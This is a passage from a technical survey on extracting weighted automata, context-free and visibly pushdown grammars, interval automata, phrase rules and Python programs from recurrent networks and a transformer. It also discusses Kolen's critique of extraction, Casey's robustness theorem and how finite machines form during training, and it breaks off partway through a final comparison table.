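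The result can also depend heavily on the tolerance t. For SPiCe 1, with a tolerance of 0.1, the algorithm accepted an automaton with one state and a word error rate of 37.6 per cent. With a tolerance of 0.05, and without the thresholds that normally exclude unlikely strings, it produced an automaton with 152 states and an error rate of 9.3 per cent. Weiss and colleagues suggest starting with a large t and lowering it if the algorithm stops too soon. *An L\* Algorithm for Deterministic Weighted Regular Languages* (2024) also adapts L\* to deterministic weighted automata.

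### Finding counterexamples by regression

*Weighted Automata Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks via Regression on State Spaces* (Okudono, Waga and colleagues, 2019) uses queries to extract full WFAs. The learner extends the table until every new row is approximately a weighted sum of existing ones, then proposes a WFA. A counterexample is a string on which the network's and the WFA's values differ by at least 0.05.

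To find a counterexample, the method adapts the idea of comparing the network's hidden states with the states of the hypothesis. After reading a string, a WFA has a vector of weights rather than a single state, so the method uses regression to predict this vector from the network's hidden state. The search first extends the strings whose predicted vectors are far from those of strings it has already tested. It stops extending a string when more than M tested strings have similar vectors.

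The regression-based method was tested on LSTMs trained to imitate random weighted finite automata (WFAs) with 10 to 20 states and values between 0 and 1. With M = 5, the mean squared error between the network and the extracted WFA was 0.00044, a typical difference of about 0.02, and the average running time was 6,394 seconds. A simple search that tried strings in order of length reached an error of 0.00042 in 6,549 seconds, so the regression gave no clear advantage here.

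The regression was more useful when the training data excluded certain patterns, such as a symbol that returns after a different one. Okudono and colleagues report the best overall accuracy for M = 2 in this case, though the longest simple search did better in three of the eight settings. They suspect that a network behaves erratically on patterns absent from its training data, so counterexamples with such patterns make the WFA worse. The search examines fewer of these counterexamples when M is small.

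They also trained a network on a function that no WFA can represent, which assigns 0 to strings with unbalanced parentheses and 1 − (1/2)ᴺ to balanced ones, where N is the deepest nesting. The extracted WFA handled nesting to depth one with M = 5 and depth two with M = 15. When they ignored negligible weights, the remaining transitions formed a human-readable nondeterministic automaton for balanced parentheses up to that depth.

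The extracted WFAs ran about 1,300 times faster than the networks. This figure is hard to interpret because the networks ran on a graphics processor and the WFAs on an ordinary one. Marzouk and de la Higuera also point out that the regression method has no theoretical guarantee.

### Thousands of words

*Weighted Automata Extraction and Explanation of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) extracts weighted automata from two LSTM text classifiers, one that sorts news titles into seven topics and one that recognizes toxic comments. The method uses k-means to cluster the class probabilities that the network outputs after each word, and each cluster becomes a state. The matrix for a word contains the frequencies with which that word led from one state to another. These weights are never negative, and each row adds up to 1.

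The difficulty is that most words are rare. The news data have 20,317 different words, and Wei and colleagues estimate that half of them occur at most about twice. With 40 states, the matrix for a word that occurs twice has data in at most two of its 40 rows.

They fill the empty rows by combining two assumptions, that the word acts as it does in similar states and that it leaves the state unchanged. For example, suppose a word has led from state 1 once to state 1 and three times to state 2, and from state 2 once to state 1 and once to state 2. It has never occurred in state 3, so that row is empty. If state 1 is similar enough to state 3 that its counts get twice the weight of state 2's, the combined counts give probabilities of 0.3 for state 1 and 0.7 for state 2. Giving equal weight to staying in state 3 produces the row (0.15, 0.35, 0.5).

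| Version of the WFA | Agreement with the network, news | Agreement, comments |
|---|---|---|
| empty rows left at zero | 26% | 57% |
| empty rows filled evenly | 60% | 86% |
| empty rows filled from similar states | 80% | 91% |
| plus a fixed chance of staying in the same state | 82% | 92% |
| plus transitions from altered copies of the texts | 84% | 94% |

The researchers added the fixed chance of staying in the same state, which applies to every word, as a correction; they did not observe it in the network. It made the automaton agree with the network's final label more often, but made its class probabilities less similar to the network's. Much of the automaton's behaviour on rare words therefore comes from the assumptions used to fill the gaps.

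The 20,317 matrices have 1,600 entries each, too many to read, so Wei and colleagues summarize them by calculating how much each word shifts the probability of each class, averaged over all states. The top words for sport include "players" and "coach", and those for health include "disease" and, less obviously, "crackers". This averaging discards the order of the words, which an automaton is supposed to capture.

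The matrices helped to predict the network's mistakes. "Exercise" and "sports" are similar in meaning but have very different matrices. The network classified "exercise helps her age swimmingly" as health with a probability of 98.9 per cent. When "sports" replaced "exercise", it classified the sentence as sport with a probability of 92.7 per cent. In the news data, replacing the most influential word with a near-synonym that had a different matrix misled the network in 34 per cent of cases, compared with 17 per cent for ordinary near-synonyms.

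### Negative weights and readability

The methods need different kinds of access and give the reader very different things:

| Method | Access needed | Data in the experiments | What the reader gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stochastic machine | hidden states | a recorded sequence | regions and transition frequencies |
| Spectral method | values of whole strings | all combinations of up to 1,400 prefixes and 1,400 suffixes, for each block | up to 100 states, weights of either sign |
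| Query learning with a tolerance | next-symbol probabilities | up to 5,000 prefixes and 100 suffixes, plus 500 samples per equivalence query | one state at a time, with 1 to 5,000 states |
| Queries with regression | values of whole strings, hidden states | strings chosen by the search, for up to 10,000 seconds | weights of either sign, often more states than the source automaton |
| Clustered outputs | class probabilities after each word | training texts and altered copies | 20 or 40 states, one matrix per word |

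A common objection to spectral WFAs is that a matrix with negative weights explains little. A reader can follow a string through a DFA from state to state, but in the WFA that counts a's, a string has weight on both states at once, and one transition has a weight of −1, which can't be a probability.

Ayache and colleagues accept that large WFAs are hard to read, but point out that the user can choose a small rank. For one synthetic problem, they draw a five-state WFA whose NDCG is above 0.99, leaving out all transitions with weights below 0.05. They also argue that WFAs take less computation to run than networks. Eyraud and Ayache (2021), in *Distillation of weighted automata from recurrent neural networks using a spectral approach*, therefore describe the method as distillation, which means replacing a large model with a smaller one that imitates it. Saving computation is a good reason to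 extract a WFA, but it doesn't make the WFA easier to understand.

A negative number can have a clear meaning. In the one-state WFA for the toy network, the weight −0.9 means that reading a flips the sign and shrinks the value by a tenth. Fishell, Kouteili and Santolucito (2026), in *Warm Starting State-Space Models with Automata Learning*, go in the opposite direction and build a given automaton into a linear state-space model. They chose the coordinates to make the meaning clear, with each state represented by a vector with a single 1, so a transition adds −1 at the old state and 1 at the new one.

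Spectral extraction chooses its coordinates for numerical reasons, and this is a more serious problem than the negative weights. Another WFA for the number of a's has start vector (1, 0), end vector (0, 1) and M[a] = [[1, 1], [0, 1]], and M[b] is again the identity matrix. It has no negative weights and is easy to read. Every path starts in state 1, moves to state 2 at one of the a's and stays there, so there is one path for each a. The two automata differ only by a change of coordinates, so the −1 in the first is not evidence about the function or about a network that computes it.

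A user could look for coordinates that make the weights easier to interpret, but such coordinates don't always exist. Ayache and colleagues note that WFAs can represent some probability distributions that no probabilistic automaton can, and any WFA for such a distribution must have some negative weights.

A program can analyse a WFA even if people can't interpret its weights. Okudono and colleagues mention distance measures between WFAs, which could be used to estimate how far apart two networks are by comparing the automata extracted from them. The estimate would include the errors of both extractions, so a small distance between the networks would be indistinguishable from extraction error.

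## Rules beyond finite automata: grammars, infinite alphabets, phrases and programs

Weighted automata extend finite automata with numbers. Some researchers have instead replaced the automaton with a different kind of rule, because for some languages and tasks no finite automaton exists, or the smallest one is very large.

### Why brackets outgrow a finite automaton

No DFA accepts exactly the strings of balanced brackets, because the count it has to remember has no upper limit, as with n a's followed by n b's. A DFA can handle brackets only up to a fixed depth (the number open at once). With one type of bracket, it needs a state for each number of open brackets, plus a garbage state. With round and square brackets, it also has to remember the type of every open bracket, because ([ can only close with ]). There are 2ᵏ possible sequences of k open brackets, so each extra level doubles the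 number of states.

| Maximum depth | States, one type of bracket | States, two types | States, three types |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 2 | 4 | 8 | 14 |
| 5 | 7 | 64 | 365 |
| 10 | 12 | 2,048 | 88,574 |
| 20 | 22 | 2,097,152 | about 5.2 billion |

A context-free grammar avoids this growth because its rules can refer to themselves. Four rules cover two types of bracket at every depth:

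D → nothing, D → (D), D → [D], D → DD

The grammar is much shorter, but it may match a trained network less well than a large DFA would. *Synthesizing Context-free Grammars from Recurrent Neural Networks* (Yellin and Weiss, 2021) notes that a network with fixed precision can learn such a language only up to a fixed depth. Mali, Ororbia and colleagues found in experiments that recurrent networks without an external memory could not recognize languages with two types of bracket. A grammar that is correct at every depth therefore describes the language the network was meant to learn and will disagree with the network at great depths. Yellin and Weiss want this disagreement because they hope to use the grammar to correct the network on deeply nested strings.

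### A grammar from a series of automata

When L\* learns from a network trained on brackets, it produces larger and larger DFAs as hypotheses. Yellin and Weiss look for the rule by which these DFAs grow.

For strings of n a's followed by n b's, the first DFA might accept only ab, the second ab and aabb, and the third aaabbb as well. The algorithm compares the first two and finds that the second has an extra path for ab, attached at the state between the original a and b. It turns this into a rule that another ab may appear between the a and the b of any ab. The resulting grammar, Z → ab and Z → aZb, generates the strings for every n.

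Yellin and Weiss prove that their algorithm recovers the rules if the series of DFAs follows them exactly. The series from a real network rarely does, because the network may have learned the language imperfectly, and L\* may add several pieces at once or propose DFAs with the wrong structure at the start. The algorithm therefore ignores any piece that appears only once in the series, on the assumption that errors rarely repeat.

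They trained small LSTMs on 15 languages and compared each extracted grammar with the one that had generated the training strings. Ten grammars were correct, one was partly correct and four were wrong. The method handled delimiters that were a fixed sequence of several symbols, and delimiters that could be any one of several single symbols. All four failures were on languages that combined the two, such as one whose opening delimiter could be either ab or c. The partly correct grammar was for a language with three types of bracket. The number of types does not explain the error, because the method succeeded with two types and with four.

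### Grammars with visible nesting

A pushdown automaton is a finite automaton with a stack, a store where items can be added or removed only at the top. In a visibly pushdown automaton, the input symbol alone determines what happens to the stack. An opening bracket always adds an item ("push"), a closing bracket always removes one ("pop"), and any other symbol leaves the stack unchanged. Visibly pushdown grammars describe the same languages.

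This restriction excludes some context-free languages, including palindromes, as Barbot, Bollig and colleagues point out. To check a palindrome with a stack, an automaton would have to push each letter in the first half and pop it in the second, but here the same letter can't trigger both actions.

In return, visibly pushdown languages are easier to analyse. An algorithm can decide whether two visibly pushdown grammars describe the same language, which is impossible for context-free grammars in general. This is useful for verification, where a user compares the extracted grammar with a specification. However, Kopczyński (2015) proves in *Invisible pushdown languages* that no algorithm can decide whether some regular language separates two given visibly pushdown languages, meaning that it contains one and shares no string with the other.

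The user usually has to know in advance which symbols push and which pop. Muškardin and Burgstaller (2025), in *Passive Model Learning of Visibly Deterministic Context-free Grammars*, also assume this is known, for an algorithm that learns from labelled examples instead of queries. The division is obvious for brackets or the tags in a web page, but it may not be when a network is trained on data whose structure nobody knows.

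Barbot and colleagues used this restriction in *Extracting Context-Free Grammars from Recurrent Neural Networks using Tree-Automata Learning* (2021). Their method turns each balanced string into a tree and learns an automaton that reads trees. With a for an opening bracket and b for a closing one, the string aabb becomes

a(a(□, b(□)), b(□))

where □ is an empty leaf. Each a has two branches. The left one contains whatever stands inside the brackets, and the right one starts with the matching b and continues with whatever follows it.

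A tree automaton works from the leaves to the root and gives each node a state that depends on its symbol and the states of its branches. For one type of bracket, two states are enough:

| Node | Branches | State of the node |
|---|---|---|
| □ | none | balanced |
| b | balanced | closing |
| a | left balanced, right closing | balanced |

The automaton accepts a tree if its root is "balanced" and rejects any tree with a combination not in the table. In aabb, both b's are "closing", which makes first the inner a and then the outer a "balanced". The same two states work at any depth. A second type of bracket adds only one state, because each type needs its own "closing" state, whereas a DFA needs 2,048 states for two types at depth 10.

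To learn the tree automaton, Barbot and colleagues use a version of L\* whose observation table has trees as rows and trees with a gap as columns. They answer a membership query by converting the tree into a string and running the network on it. For equivalence queries, they combine random sampling with an A\* search that uses the network's hidden states to explore the most promising candidates first. They then convert the learned automaton into a grammar.

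They tested the method on recurrent networks from the literature and described the results as good but preliminary. When asked about algorithms that learn visibly pushdown automata directly, they said these might need fewer queries for some languages, but that they had not yet compared the two approaches.

### Strings the grammar leaves out

The trees in this method represent only balanced strings. According to *A Survey of Model Learning Techniques for Recurrent Neural Networks*, this restriction is for convenience, since every push then has exactly one matching pop. When the learner produces a tree that doesn't have the required form, the method rejects it without running the network, so the extracted grammar rejects every unbalanced string, even if the network accepts it.

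Da Silva and Yovine (2026), in *Learning of Tree Automata Applied to Neural Language Acceptors*, change the equivalence query and this automatic rejection. They replace the A\* search with random sampling of trees, with a PAC guarantee, so the method needs only the network's accept or reject decisions and also works on transformers.

They also run the network on malformed trees that spell unbalanced strings. For example, if the right branch of the outer a in the tree for aabb is an empty leaf, the tree spells aab. The method automatically rejects malformed trees that spell a balanced string, because a correct tree for that string already records the network's answer.

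In their experiments, da Silva and Yovine ran both the earlier and the new way of answering queries. For the earlier one, they added a monitor that recorded the network's decisions on unbalanced strings without passing those decisions to the learner.

| Target | Learner receives the answers on unbalanced strings | States in the tree automaton | Queries on unbalanced strings | Accepted by the target |
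|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts every string | no | 2 | 684 | 684 |
| Accepts every string | yes | 21 | 33,478 | 33,478 |
| Accepts balanced strings, also after one extra closing bracket | no | 2 | 708 | 134 |
| Accepts balanced strings, also after one extra closing bracket | yes | 12 | 8,576 | 1,777 |
| Transformer trained on one type of bracket | no | 2 | 78 | 33 |
| Transformer trained on one type of bracket | yes | 53 | 12,001 | 9,535 |

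They also tested 15 languages from the work of Barbot and colleagues. The two versions gave identical results on these languages, with between one and four states, and none of the 24,228 queries on unbalanced strings led to acceptance. These targets were visibly pushdown languages by construction, so the test shows that the software works but provides no evidence about trained networks.

For the transformer, both versions extracted a grammar for balanced brackets, the language it was trained on. A user who had only this grammar would conclude that the transformer had learned to check brackets, but the transformer accepted about four in five of the unbalanced strings that the extended learner tried, some with too many opening brackets and some with too many closing ones. This share is not an error rate, because the learner chose its queries based on earlier answers and several trees can yield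 the same string. Still, a single accepted unbalanced string proves that no visibly pushdown grammar with this division into push and pop symbols matches the transformer exactly.

The tree automaton and the list of accepted strings contain the extra information, but the grammar does not and still covers only balanced strings. For the target that allowed one extra closing bracket, every accepted unbalanced string had too many closing brackets, so the error could be identified from the list. Getting this information took about 11 times as many membership queries for that target and 100 times as many for the transformer (13,594 compared with 136).

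The larger tree automaton also made the transformer's grammar longer, with 259 rules instead of two, although most were duplicates or could never apply. Cleaning up such a grammar is harder than minimizing a DFA because a visibly pushdown language generally has no unique smallest automaton. The evidence on transformers comes from a single model. Da Silva and Yovine tried another, but it rejected every non-empty string they sampled, and both versions returned a one-state automaton.

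### Intervals instead of symbols

Grammars still need a finite alphabet, but many recurrent networks take measurements such as temperatures or prices as input. The usual solution is to convert the numbers into symbols before training. Slimi and colleagues instead train the network on the numbers directly, then extract a lattice automaton, whose transitions are labelled with intervals. If each input is a vector, each label is a box, with one interval per dimension.

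The user first divides the inputs into a finite number of classes, such as negative and non-negative numbers. The method then builds a prefix tree from recorded runs of the network. Inputs in the same class follow the same branch, which is labelled with an interval that widens to include them. If four sequences begin with 1.4, 3.39, 1.9 and 2.3, the tree has a single branch for them, with the interval from 1.4 to 3.39.

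The method next merges tree nodes, using the same kind of similarity test as Merrill and Tsilivis. A node can now represent many hidden states, so it stores a box that contains all of them, and the test compares the centres of the boxes. When merging two nodes brings together two transitions of the same class, the method joins their intervals into one.

The finished automaton accepts every recorded sequence that the network accepted. It may also accept sequences that the network rejects, because an interval includes numbers between the recorded ones. And it may reject sequences that the network accepts, for instance if an input is 5 but the interval ends at 3.39 and no other transition covers 5.

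To test the method, Slimi and colleagues adapted the Tomita grammars to numbers between −10 and 10, replacing one symbol with non-negative numbers and the other with negative numbers. Grammar 4, for example, forbids three negative numbers in a row. The extracted automata agreed with the networks on every test sequence for all seven languages, and extraction took a few seconds. These figures replace those in an earlier version of the paper, which were affected by errors in the merging and minimization code.

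The automata had exactly as many states as those for the original Tomita grammars. This is expected if the user's classes meet at zero, because the classes then correspond to the two original symbols, leaving only the original Tomita problem. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about the harder task of finding the right classes for an unknown language.

The method can detect some bad choices of boundary. Suppose the network accepts only non-negative numbers, but the user puts the boundary at 1. The inputs 0.5 and −0.5 then fall into the same class, although the network accepts the first and rejects the second. If both occur in the sample, the conflict shows that the division is too coarse, and the user can try a finer one. With many dimensions, refining the division takes a lot of computation, for the same reason that a grid over the hidden states does.

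### Phrases from sentiment classifiers

For text, a large vocabulary is a problem even though it is finite. In *Automatic Rule Extraction from Long Short Term Memory Networks* (2017), Murdoch and Szlam look for phrases that consistently push an LSTM towards one answer, such as "positive" for a review, rather than extracting a machine.

An LSTM stores information in a cell state c, which it updates at every word. After the last word, T, it computes the hidden state as o · tanh(c(T)), where the output gate o determines how much of each cell entry to pass on. A class's score is a weighted sum of the hidden state's entries. Since the cell state starts at zero, this score splits exactly into one contribution per word:

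contribution of word t = w · (o · [tanh(c(t)) − tanh(c(t−1))])

where w contains the weights for the class. The contributions add up to the full score because all the intermediate terms cancel. In a review that reads "not very good", for instance, the contributions to "positive" might be −1.0, −0.1 and 0.5, which gives a total of −0.6. A refined version also allows for the information that the LSTM forgets after later words.

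Murdoch and Szlam score a phrase by combining the contributions of its words and averaging over the texts in which it occurs. A vocabulary of 10,000 words has a trillion possible three-word phrases, so they consider only phrases that occur in the texts and whose words all clearly favour the same class. They then rank the phrases by score and build a simple classifier, which searches a text for each phrase in order and assigns the class favoured by the first one it finds.

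On two collections of reviews, this classifier kept most of the LSTM's accuracy. The test did not measure fidelity.

A list of phrases is easy to read, and a large vocabulary doesn't make the individual rules more complicated. But the list has no states, so it can't represent how one part of a text changes the effect of another unless both parts are in the same phrase. If a reviewer praises a restaurant and then explains that the praise applies only to its previous owner, the classifier may label the review based on the praise alone.

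### Programs from hidden states

A program can be shorter than an automaton when the states follow a pattern. Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI Black Box*, extract short Python programs from recurrent networks with a method called MIPS. It works as follows:

1. Train small networks on a task and keep the smallest one that learns it.
2. Simplify the network by changing the coordinates of its hidden state, which leaves its answers unchanged.
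3. Look for a way to convert the hidden states into integers or bits.
4. Record how these integers or bits change with each input, and which output they give.
5. Search for a short formula that reproduces each of these tables, and write the formulas as a program.

In the steep toy network, for example, the hidden state soon settles near 0.995 or −0.995, so a single bit can represent it. If the bit is 0 for an even number of a's and 1 for an odd number, and the input is 1 for a and 0 for b, the table is:

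| Old bit | Input | New bit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

The search would find "new bit = old bit XOR input", where XOR gives 1 if exactly one of the two values is 1.

With only two states, the program is hardly simpler than the automaton. The advantage is clearer for a network that counts a's. If its hidden states are evenly spaced along a line, the method can number them 0, 1, 2 and so on, and the formula is "new count = old count + input". An automaton that counts to 1,000 needs 1,001 states. The program also gives the right answer at 1,001, where the network may fail, so the program can be more accurate than the network but less faithful to it, as with the bracket grammars.

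Michaud and colleagues tested MIPS on 62 algorithmic tasks that a recurrent network can learn, and it produced a correct program for 32. The language model GPT-4 solved 30 of the 62, and MIPS solved 13 that GPT-4 did not.

Many failures come from assuming that the hidden states form a regular grid. In some networks the grid was bent or noisy, and others computed with continuous values that no small set of integers could replace. Evenly spaced integers also don't fit the shallow toy network, whose hidden state shrinks in smaller and smaller steps.

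Another limit is that the method can find only short formulas, because there are too many long ones to search. With ten possible variables and operations, there are up to a million formulas of six symbols and up to ten billion of ten symbols.

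## Whether the extracted automaton describes the network or the method

Anyone who extracts an automaton, a grammar or a program has already decided what kind of rule to look for, and often how to divide the hidden states. Kolen (1993) objected to extraction in general on this basis, arguing in *Fool's Gold* that a method can find a finite-state machine in a network that does not work like one.

### Kolen's argument

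The argument has five steps:

1. A recurrent network is a dynamical system with continuous states. It applies the same functions again and again to a vector of real numbers.
2. In automata theory, two states are the same if and only if they give the same outputs for every possible future input.
3. Extraction methods instead treat hidden states as the same when they lie in one region, although two states in a region may later give different outputs.
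4. The researcher chooses the regions, and different choices can make one system look like machines of different computational classes.
5. The extracted machine, and even its class, therefore partly reflects the researcher's choice.

For step 3, Kolen gives a network with three hidden units that runs without input. It outputs A when the first unit is negative and B otherwise. He started it from 1,000 points inside a ball of radius 0.01. After ten steps, all the points gave the same output. After 17, some gave A and others B, and after 50 they had spread over the whole range of states the network visits. In a chaotic network like this, using smaller regions only delays the split. Jacobsson's CrySSMEx had the same problem and never reached a deterministic machine for its chaotic equation.

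The example for step 4 comes from Kolen and Pollack (1993), in *Apparent Computational Complexity in Physical Systems*. A point moves round a circle at constant speed, and an observer looks at it at regular intervals. With the circle cut into two halves, the observer writes r when the point is on the right and l when it is on the left. With three equal parts, the observer writes r, c or l. Suppose the point starts 1° past a boundary and moves 55° between observations. The first 20 observations, with a space after each full turn, are then:

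| Division of the circle | Observations |
|---|---|
| two halves | rrrrlll rrrllll rrrlll |
| three equal parts | rrrccll rrcclll rrccll |

With two halves, the numbers of r's and l's in a turn differ by at most one, whatever the speed, and slower points give longer runs. The turns of all such points together form a context-free language that no DFA accepts, for the same reason that no DFA accepts the language of n a's followed by n b's. If only the observer's division changes, from two halves to three parts, three counts have to match. Context-free grammars can't express this, so the turns form a context-sensitive language, the next larger class.

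This example is weaker than it looks. At any one speed, the point's turns produce at most three different strings with two halves and at most seven with three parts. Every finite set of strings is regular, so both divisions give a regular language for a single point. The larger language classes appear only when the observer pools points with different speeds. Kolen and Pollack also describe a single system whose speed drifts chaotically. Its runs reach several hundred symbols and show the same pattern.

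A trained network also differs from the rotating point because training, not the observer, fixes its output rule. The set of strings it accepts is therefore a fact about the network. A different output rule can change that set even when the hidden states update in the same way. For example, a linear network might start at h = 1, double h at every a and halve it at every b. If it accepts when h is above 0, it accepts every string, and one state is enough. If it accepts when h is at least 1, it accepts the strings with at least as many a's as b's, which no DFA can recognize. The researcher can still choose how to divide the hidden states, and Kolen's objection is strongest against that choice.

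Kolen exempts users who want only an automaton for the task and throw the network away afterwards, since how the network worked doesn't matter to them.

### Networks that withstand noise

*Stable Encoding of Finite-State Machines* responds to this criticism with a theorem from Mike Casey's *The Dynamics of Discrete-Time Computation* (1996). Casey proved that a network performing a finite-state computation must organize its state space to mimic the states of the minimal machine. The theorem concerns robust computation, in which the network keeps giving the right answers even though a little noise disturbs its state at every step.

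As *DTRNN based on sigmoid units* explains the result, the network then has one closed set of hidden states (a set that includes its boundary) for each state of the DFA. The sets don't overlap, and each has an interior, meaning that it contains some point and everything within a small distance of it. Starting from any point in a set, the network gives the same outputs as the DFA starting from the corresponding state.

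The steep toy network, which replaces h with tanh(3h) on b and with −tanh(3h) on a, meets the noise condition. Suppose noise changes h by up to 0.4 after each symbol. If h is at least 0.5, reading b gives at least tanh(1.5) = 0.905, and the noise can't bring that below 0.505. The same calculation works for a and for negative values, with the signs reversed. So h stays within two ranges, 0.5 and above or −0.5 and below, and these are the sets the theorem requires.

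The shallow network, which has 0.9 in place of 3, fails the condition at every level of noise. Its h shrinks towards 0, so noise of at most 0.001 can reverse the sign of h within 40 symbols, and noise of one millionth can do so after little more than 100. Its positive and negative states both come arbitrarily close to 0, so any closed set containing all the positive states shares the point 0 with any closed set containing all the negative ones. Without noise, however, this network accepts exactly the same strings as the steep one.

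*Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks* (Tiňo, Horne and colleagues, 1995) mentions that the noise can represent rounding errors in a computer. Ordinary floating-point rounding disturbs the network less than the noise in these examples, because it is finer for small numbers than for large ones. A 32-bit simulation of the shallow network would keep the correct sign of h for at least 800 symbols.

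Tiňo and colleagues also report that Casey proved that if a symbol leads from a DFA state back to the same state, the network must have an attracting set, which nearby hidden states move towards as the symbol repeats. In the steep network, repeated b's bring h close to 0.995 from Even and to −0.995 from Odd. In the shallow network, they bring h towards 0 from both states, so the states gradually become harder to tell apart.

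For robust networks, the theorem is a good answer to Kolen, because the regions exist and Casey showed that a fine enough grid will find them. He also concluded that networks with noise in their states can perform only finite-state computations. His original proof of this corollary contained an error, and *Correction to Proof That Recurrent Neural Networks Can Robustly Recognize Only Regular Languages* (Casey, 1998) repaired it. But a researcher has to show that a given network is robust before applying the theorem, and the network's correct answers don't show that it is.

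### A division that nobody has to choose

Step 2 of Kolen's argument suggests grouping hidden states that give the same outputs for every future input. Tiňo and colleagues do this in theory for a network that exactly mimics a finite-state machine. The groups form a machine identical to the minimal one apart from the names of its states. In both toy networks, one group contains the positive values of h and the other the negative ones.

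This division doesn't depend on the researcher's preferences, but we learn little about the mechanism from it, because any network that accepts a regular language has such groups, however it works inside. Finding them shows only that the network gives the same answers as the automaton. Casey's regions are more informative because noise can't cross the gap between them.

Query methods such as L\* apply the same criterion to strings, so they don't depend on a division of the hidden-state space. For the same reason, they can't show how the network produces its answers. For example, L\* returns the same two-state automaton for both the steep and the shallow network.

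### Counting states on finer grids

Kolen's objection would matter most for networks whose language is not regular, because every finite automaton extracted from them must be wrong on some strings. Wiles, Blair and Bodén note in *Representation Beyond Finite States* that recurrent networks can reliably represent the states of a DFA as regions, but can also learn non-regular languages.

Blair and Pollack (1995), in *Analysis of Dynamical Recognizers*, developed a test of whether an extracted automaton describes the network. They trained networks with two hidden units on Tomita's small sets of example strings. They divided the hidden states into accepting and rejecting regions, then split each region according to where the symbols 0 and 1 lead, repeating this as long as it produced new regions. They prove that if the process reaches a deterministic machine, that machine matches the network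 on every string. If the network's language is not regular, the splitting never ends.

A computer can't carry out this procedure exactly, so Blair and Pollack moved every hidden state to the nearest point on a grid. The process then always ends, because a grid has finitely many points. They compared the results on two grids:

| Tomita grammar | States, 200 × 200 grid | States, 500 × 500 grid | States in the minimal DFA |
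|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 341 | 881 | 3 |
| 3 | 272 | 808 | 5 |
| 4, after 200 epochs | 2,052 | 7,248 | 4 |
| 4, after 400 epochs | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 21 | 7 | 4 |
| 6, after 200 epochs | 7,123 | 39,200 | 3 |
| 6, after 600 epochs | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 7 | 264 | 806 | 5 |

Blair and Pollack take equal counts as a sign of a regular language and a large increase as a sign of a non-regular one. By this test, the networks for grammars 2, 3 and 7 were still non-regular after 10,000 epochs, although they classified all their training strings correctly.

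These are counts after minimization, since Blair and Pollack equate their splitting procedure with a standard minimization algorithm. This matters because unminimized counts can grow even when the language is regular, as they did in the grid search on the shallow toy network.

For grammar 5, Blair and Pollack describe the seven-state machine as a little larger than the minimal one, which has four states. But the seven-state machine had already been minimized, so the two can't accept the same language. On this grid, the network had therefore learned a different regular language that fits the same examples. Its hidden states also formed no obvious clusters, which would have made it a hard case for k-means.

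Blair and Pollack call their test strong empirical evidence, not a formal proof, and it can fail in both directions. A regular language that needs thousands of states could produce growing counts on these two grids. Equal counts can also be wrong. For example, the shallow network with the cut-off at 0.01 rejects every string of 37 or more symbols, and its minimal DFA has 73 states. But on both grids, rounding would stop h from shrinking before it reached 0.01, so the test would yield a count of two states each time.

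The network for grammar 4 shows that a very small change in the weights can separate the two kinds of behaviour. After 371 epochs it had learned the training strings, but the finer grid gave up to 2,564 states. One epoch later, the weights had moved a distance of only 0.004 and the results on the training strings were the same, but the analysis ended with the correct four-state machine.

### Finite precision

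A network on a real computer has finitely many hidden states, so it is already a finite automaton, as is any program with a fixed amount of memory, though the number of possible states is astronomically large. A network that counts open brackets in a single 32-bit number would be an automaton with up to about four billion states, but "it counts the open brackets" would be a much better description.

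Finite precision therefore can't explain why a small automaton should fit a network. For that, we would need to know why the network uses so few of the states available to it.

### How a finite machine forms during training

A possible reason comes from *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* (van Rossem and Saxe, 2025), which extracted an automaton after every epoch of training. The main task was streaming parity, in which the network must output 1 if the number of 1s so far is odd and 0 if it is even. The network had 100 hidden units and trained on all strings of up to ten symbols. The extraction method gives each training string its own state, then merges two states if their hidden vectors are closer than 1 per cent of the standard deviation of all the hidden vectors.

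At first the automaton had few states, because the small initial weights put all the hidden vectors close together. It then grew into a complete tree with a separate state for every string. Around the time the training error reached zero, states began to merge, until every transition led to an existing state and the automaton was finite. At that point, the error on longer strings dropped suddenly at every length at once. The trained network was accurate on strings of up to 10,000 symbols.

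This timing is good evidence that the merging happened in the network and not in the extraction method. The automata were extracted from strings of at most ten symbols, and the 1 per cent threshold has no effect on the network's error on longer strings. Van Rossem and Saxe also checked whether all the hidden vectors had moved closer together, which would have put more of them within the threshold, but the average distance between them increased throughout training. All 103,460 pairs of strings that merged required the same outputs after every continuation, whereas a random pair would do so about half the time.

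Their explanation relies on continuity, which means that nearby hidden vectors lead to similar outputs. Suppose two strings require the same outputs, and the network already handles one of them correctly. Moving the other string's hidden vector closer to the first one then improves its output too, so training tends to pull the two together. In a simplified model of two nearby hidden vectors, the squared distance between them at the end of training is

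D = A/2 + √(A²/4 + B)

with

A = D₀ − c · N · S, B = c · N · T

D₀ is the initial squared distance, and N is the number of continuations in the training data. S is the average squared difference between the network's initial outputs for the two strings, divided by D₀. T is the average squared difference between the correct outputs, and c is the learning speed of the hidden vectors relative to that of the outputs.

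If the two strings ever require different outputs, B and D are both positive, which keeps the vectors apart. If they always require the same outputs, B is 0, and the vectors merge completely when A is negative but stay apart when A is positive. A is more likely to be negative when there are many training strings and when the vectors start close together, as they do with small initial weights, particularly for long strings. Experiments that varied the amount of data and the initial weights found a sharp boundary between networks that memorized a tree and guessed on long strings and networks that formed a finite automaton and generalized perfectly.

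This model doesn't explain why the tree forms first. Van Rossem and Saxe address that with a second version, in which the two vectors can drift at different speeds. One may move ahead of the other, so the distance between them grows before it shrinks. They observed this pattern more often in pairs of strings with very different lengths, as the second version predicts.

The final automaton still had far more than two states because many pairs that could have merged didn't, especially those involving short strings. Only minimization reduced it to two states, Even and Odd. The minimal automaton therefore summarizes the network's outputs accurately but leaves out distinctions that remain in the network's hidden states.

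A network can also generalize without merging states. With strings of up to ten symbols, the same extraction procedure would find 21 states and no loops in the shallow toy network, because every symbol still changes the size of h by more than the threshold. Yet this network gives the right output for strings of every length. Van Rossem and Saxe found similar merging with tanh units and on tasks defined by random automata with up to seven states. They warn that an automaton may be an incomplete description when the data are more complex or continuous.

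### Three claims and the evidence for them

An extracted automaton can support three claims about a network, and each can be true without the next. The toy networks illustrate this for the two-state automaton:

| Claim | Steep network | Shallow network | Shallow network with a cut-off at 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| same answers on the tested strings, here up to ten symbols | yes | yes | yes |
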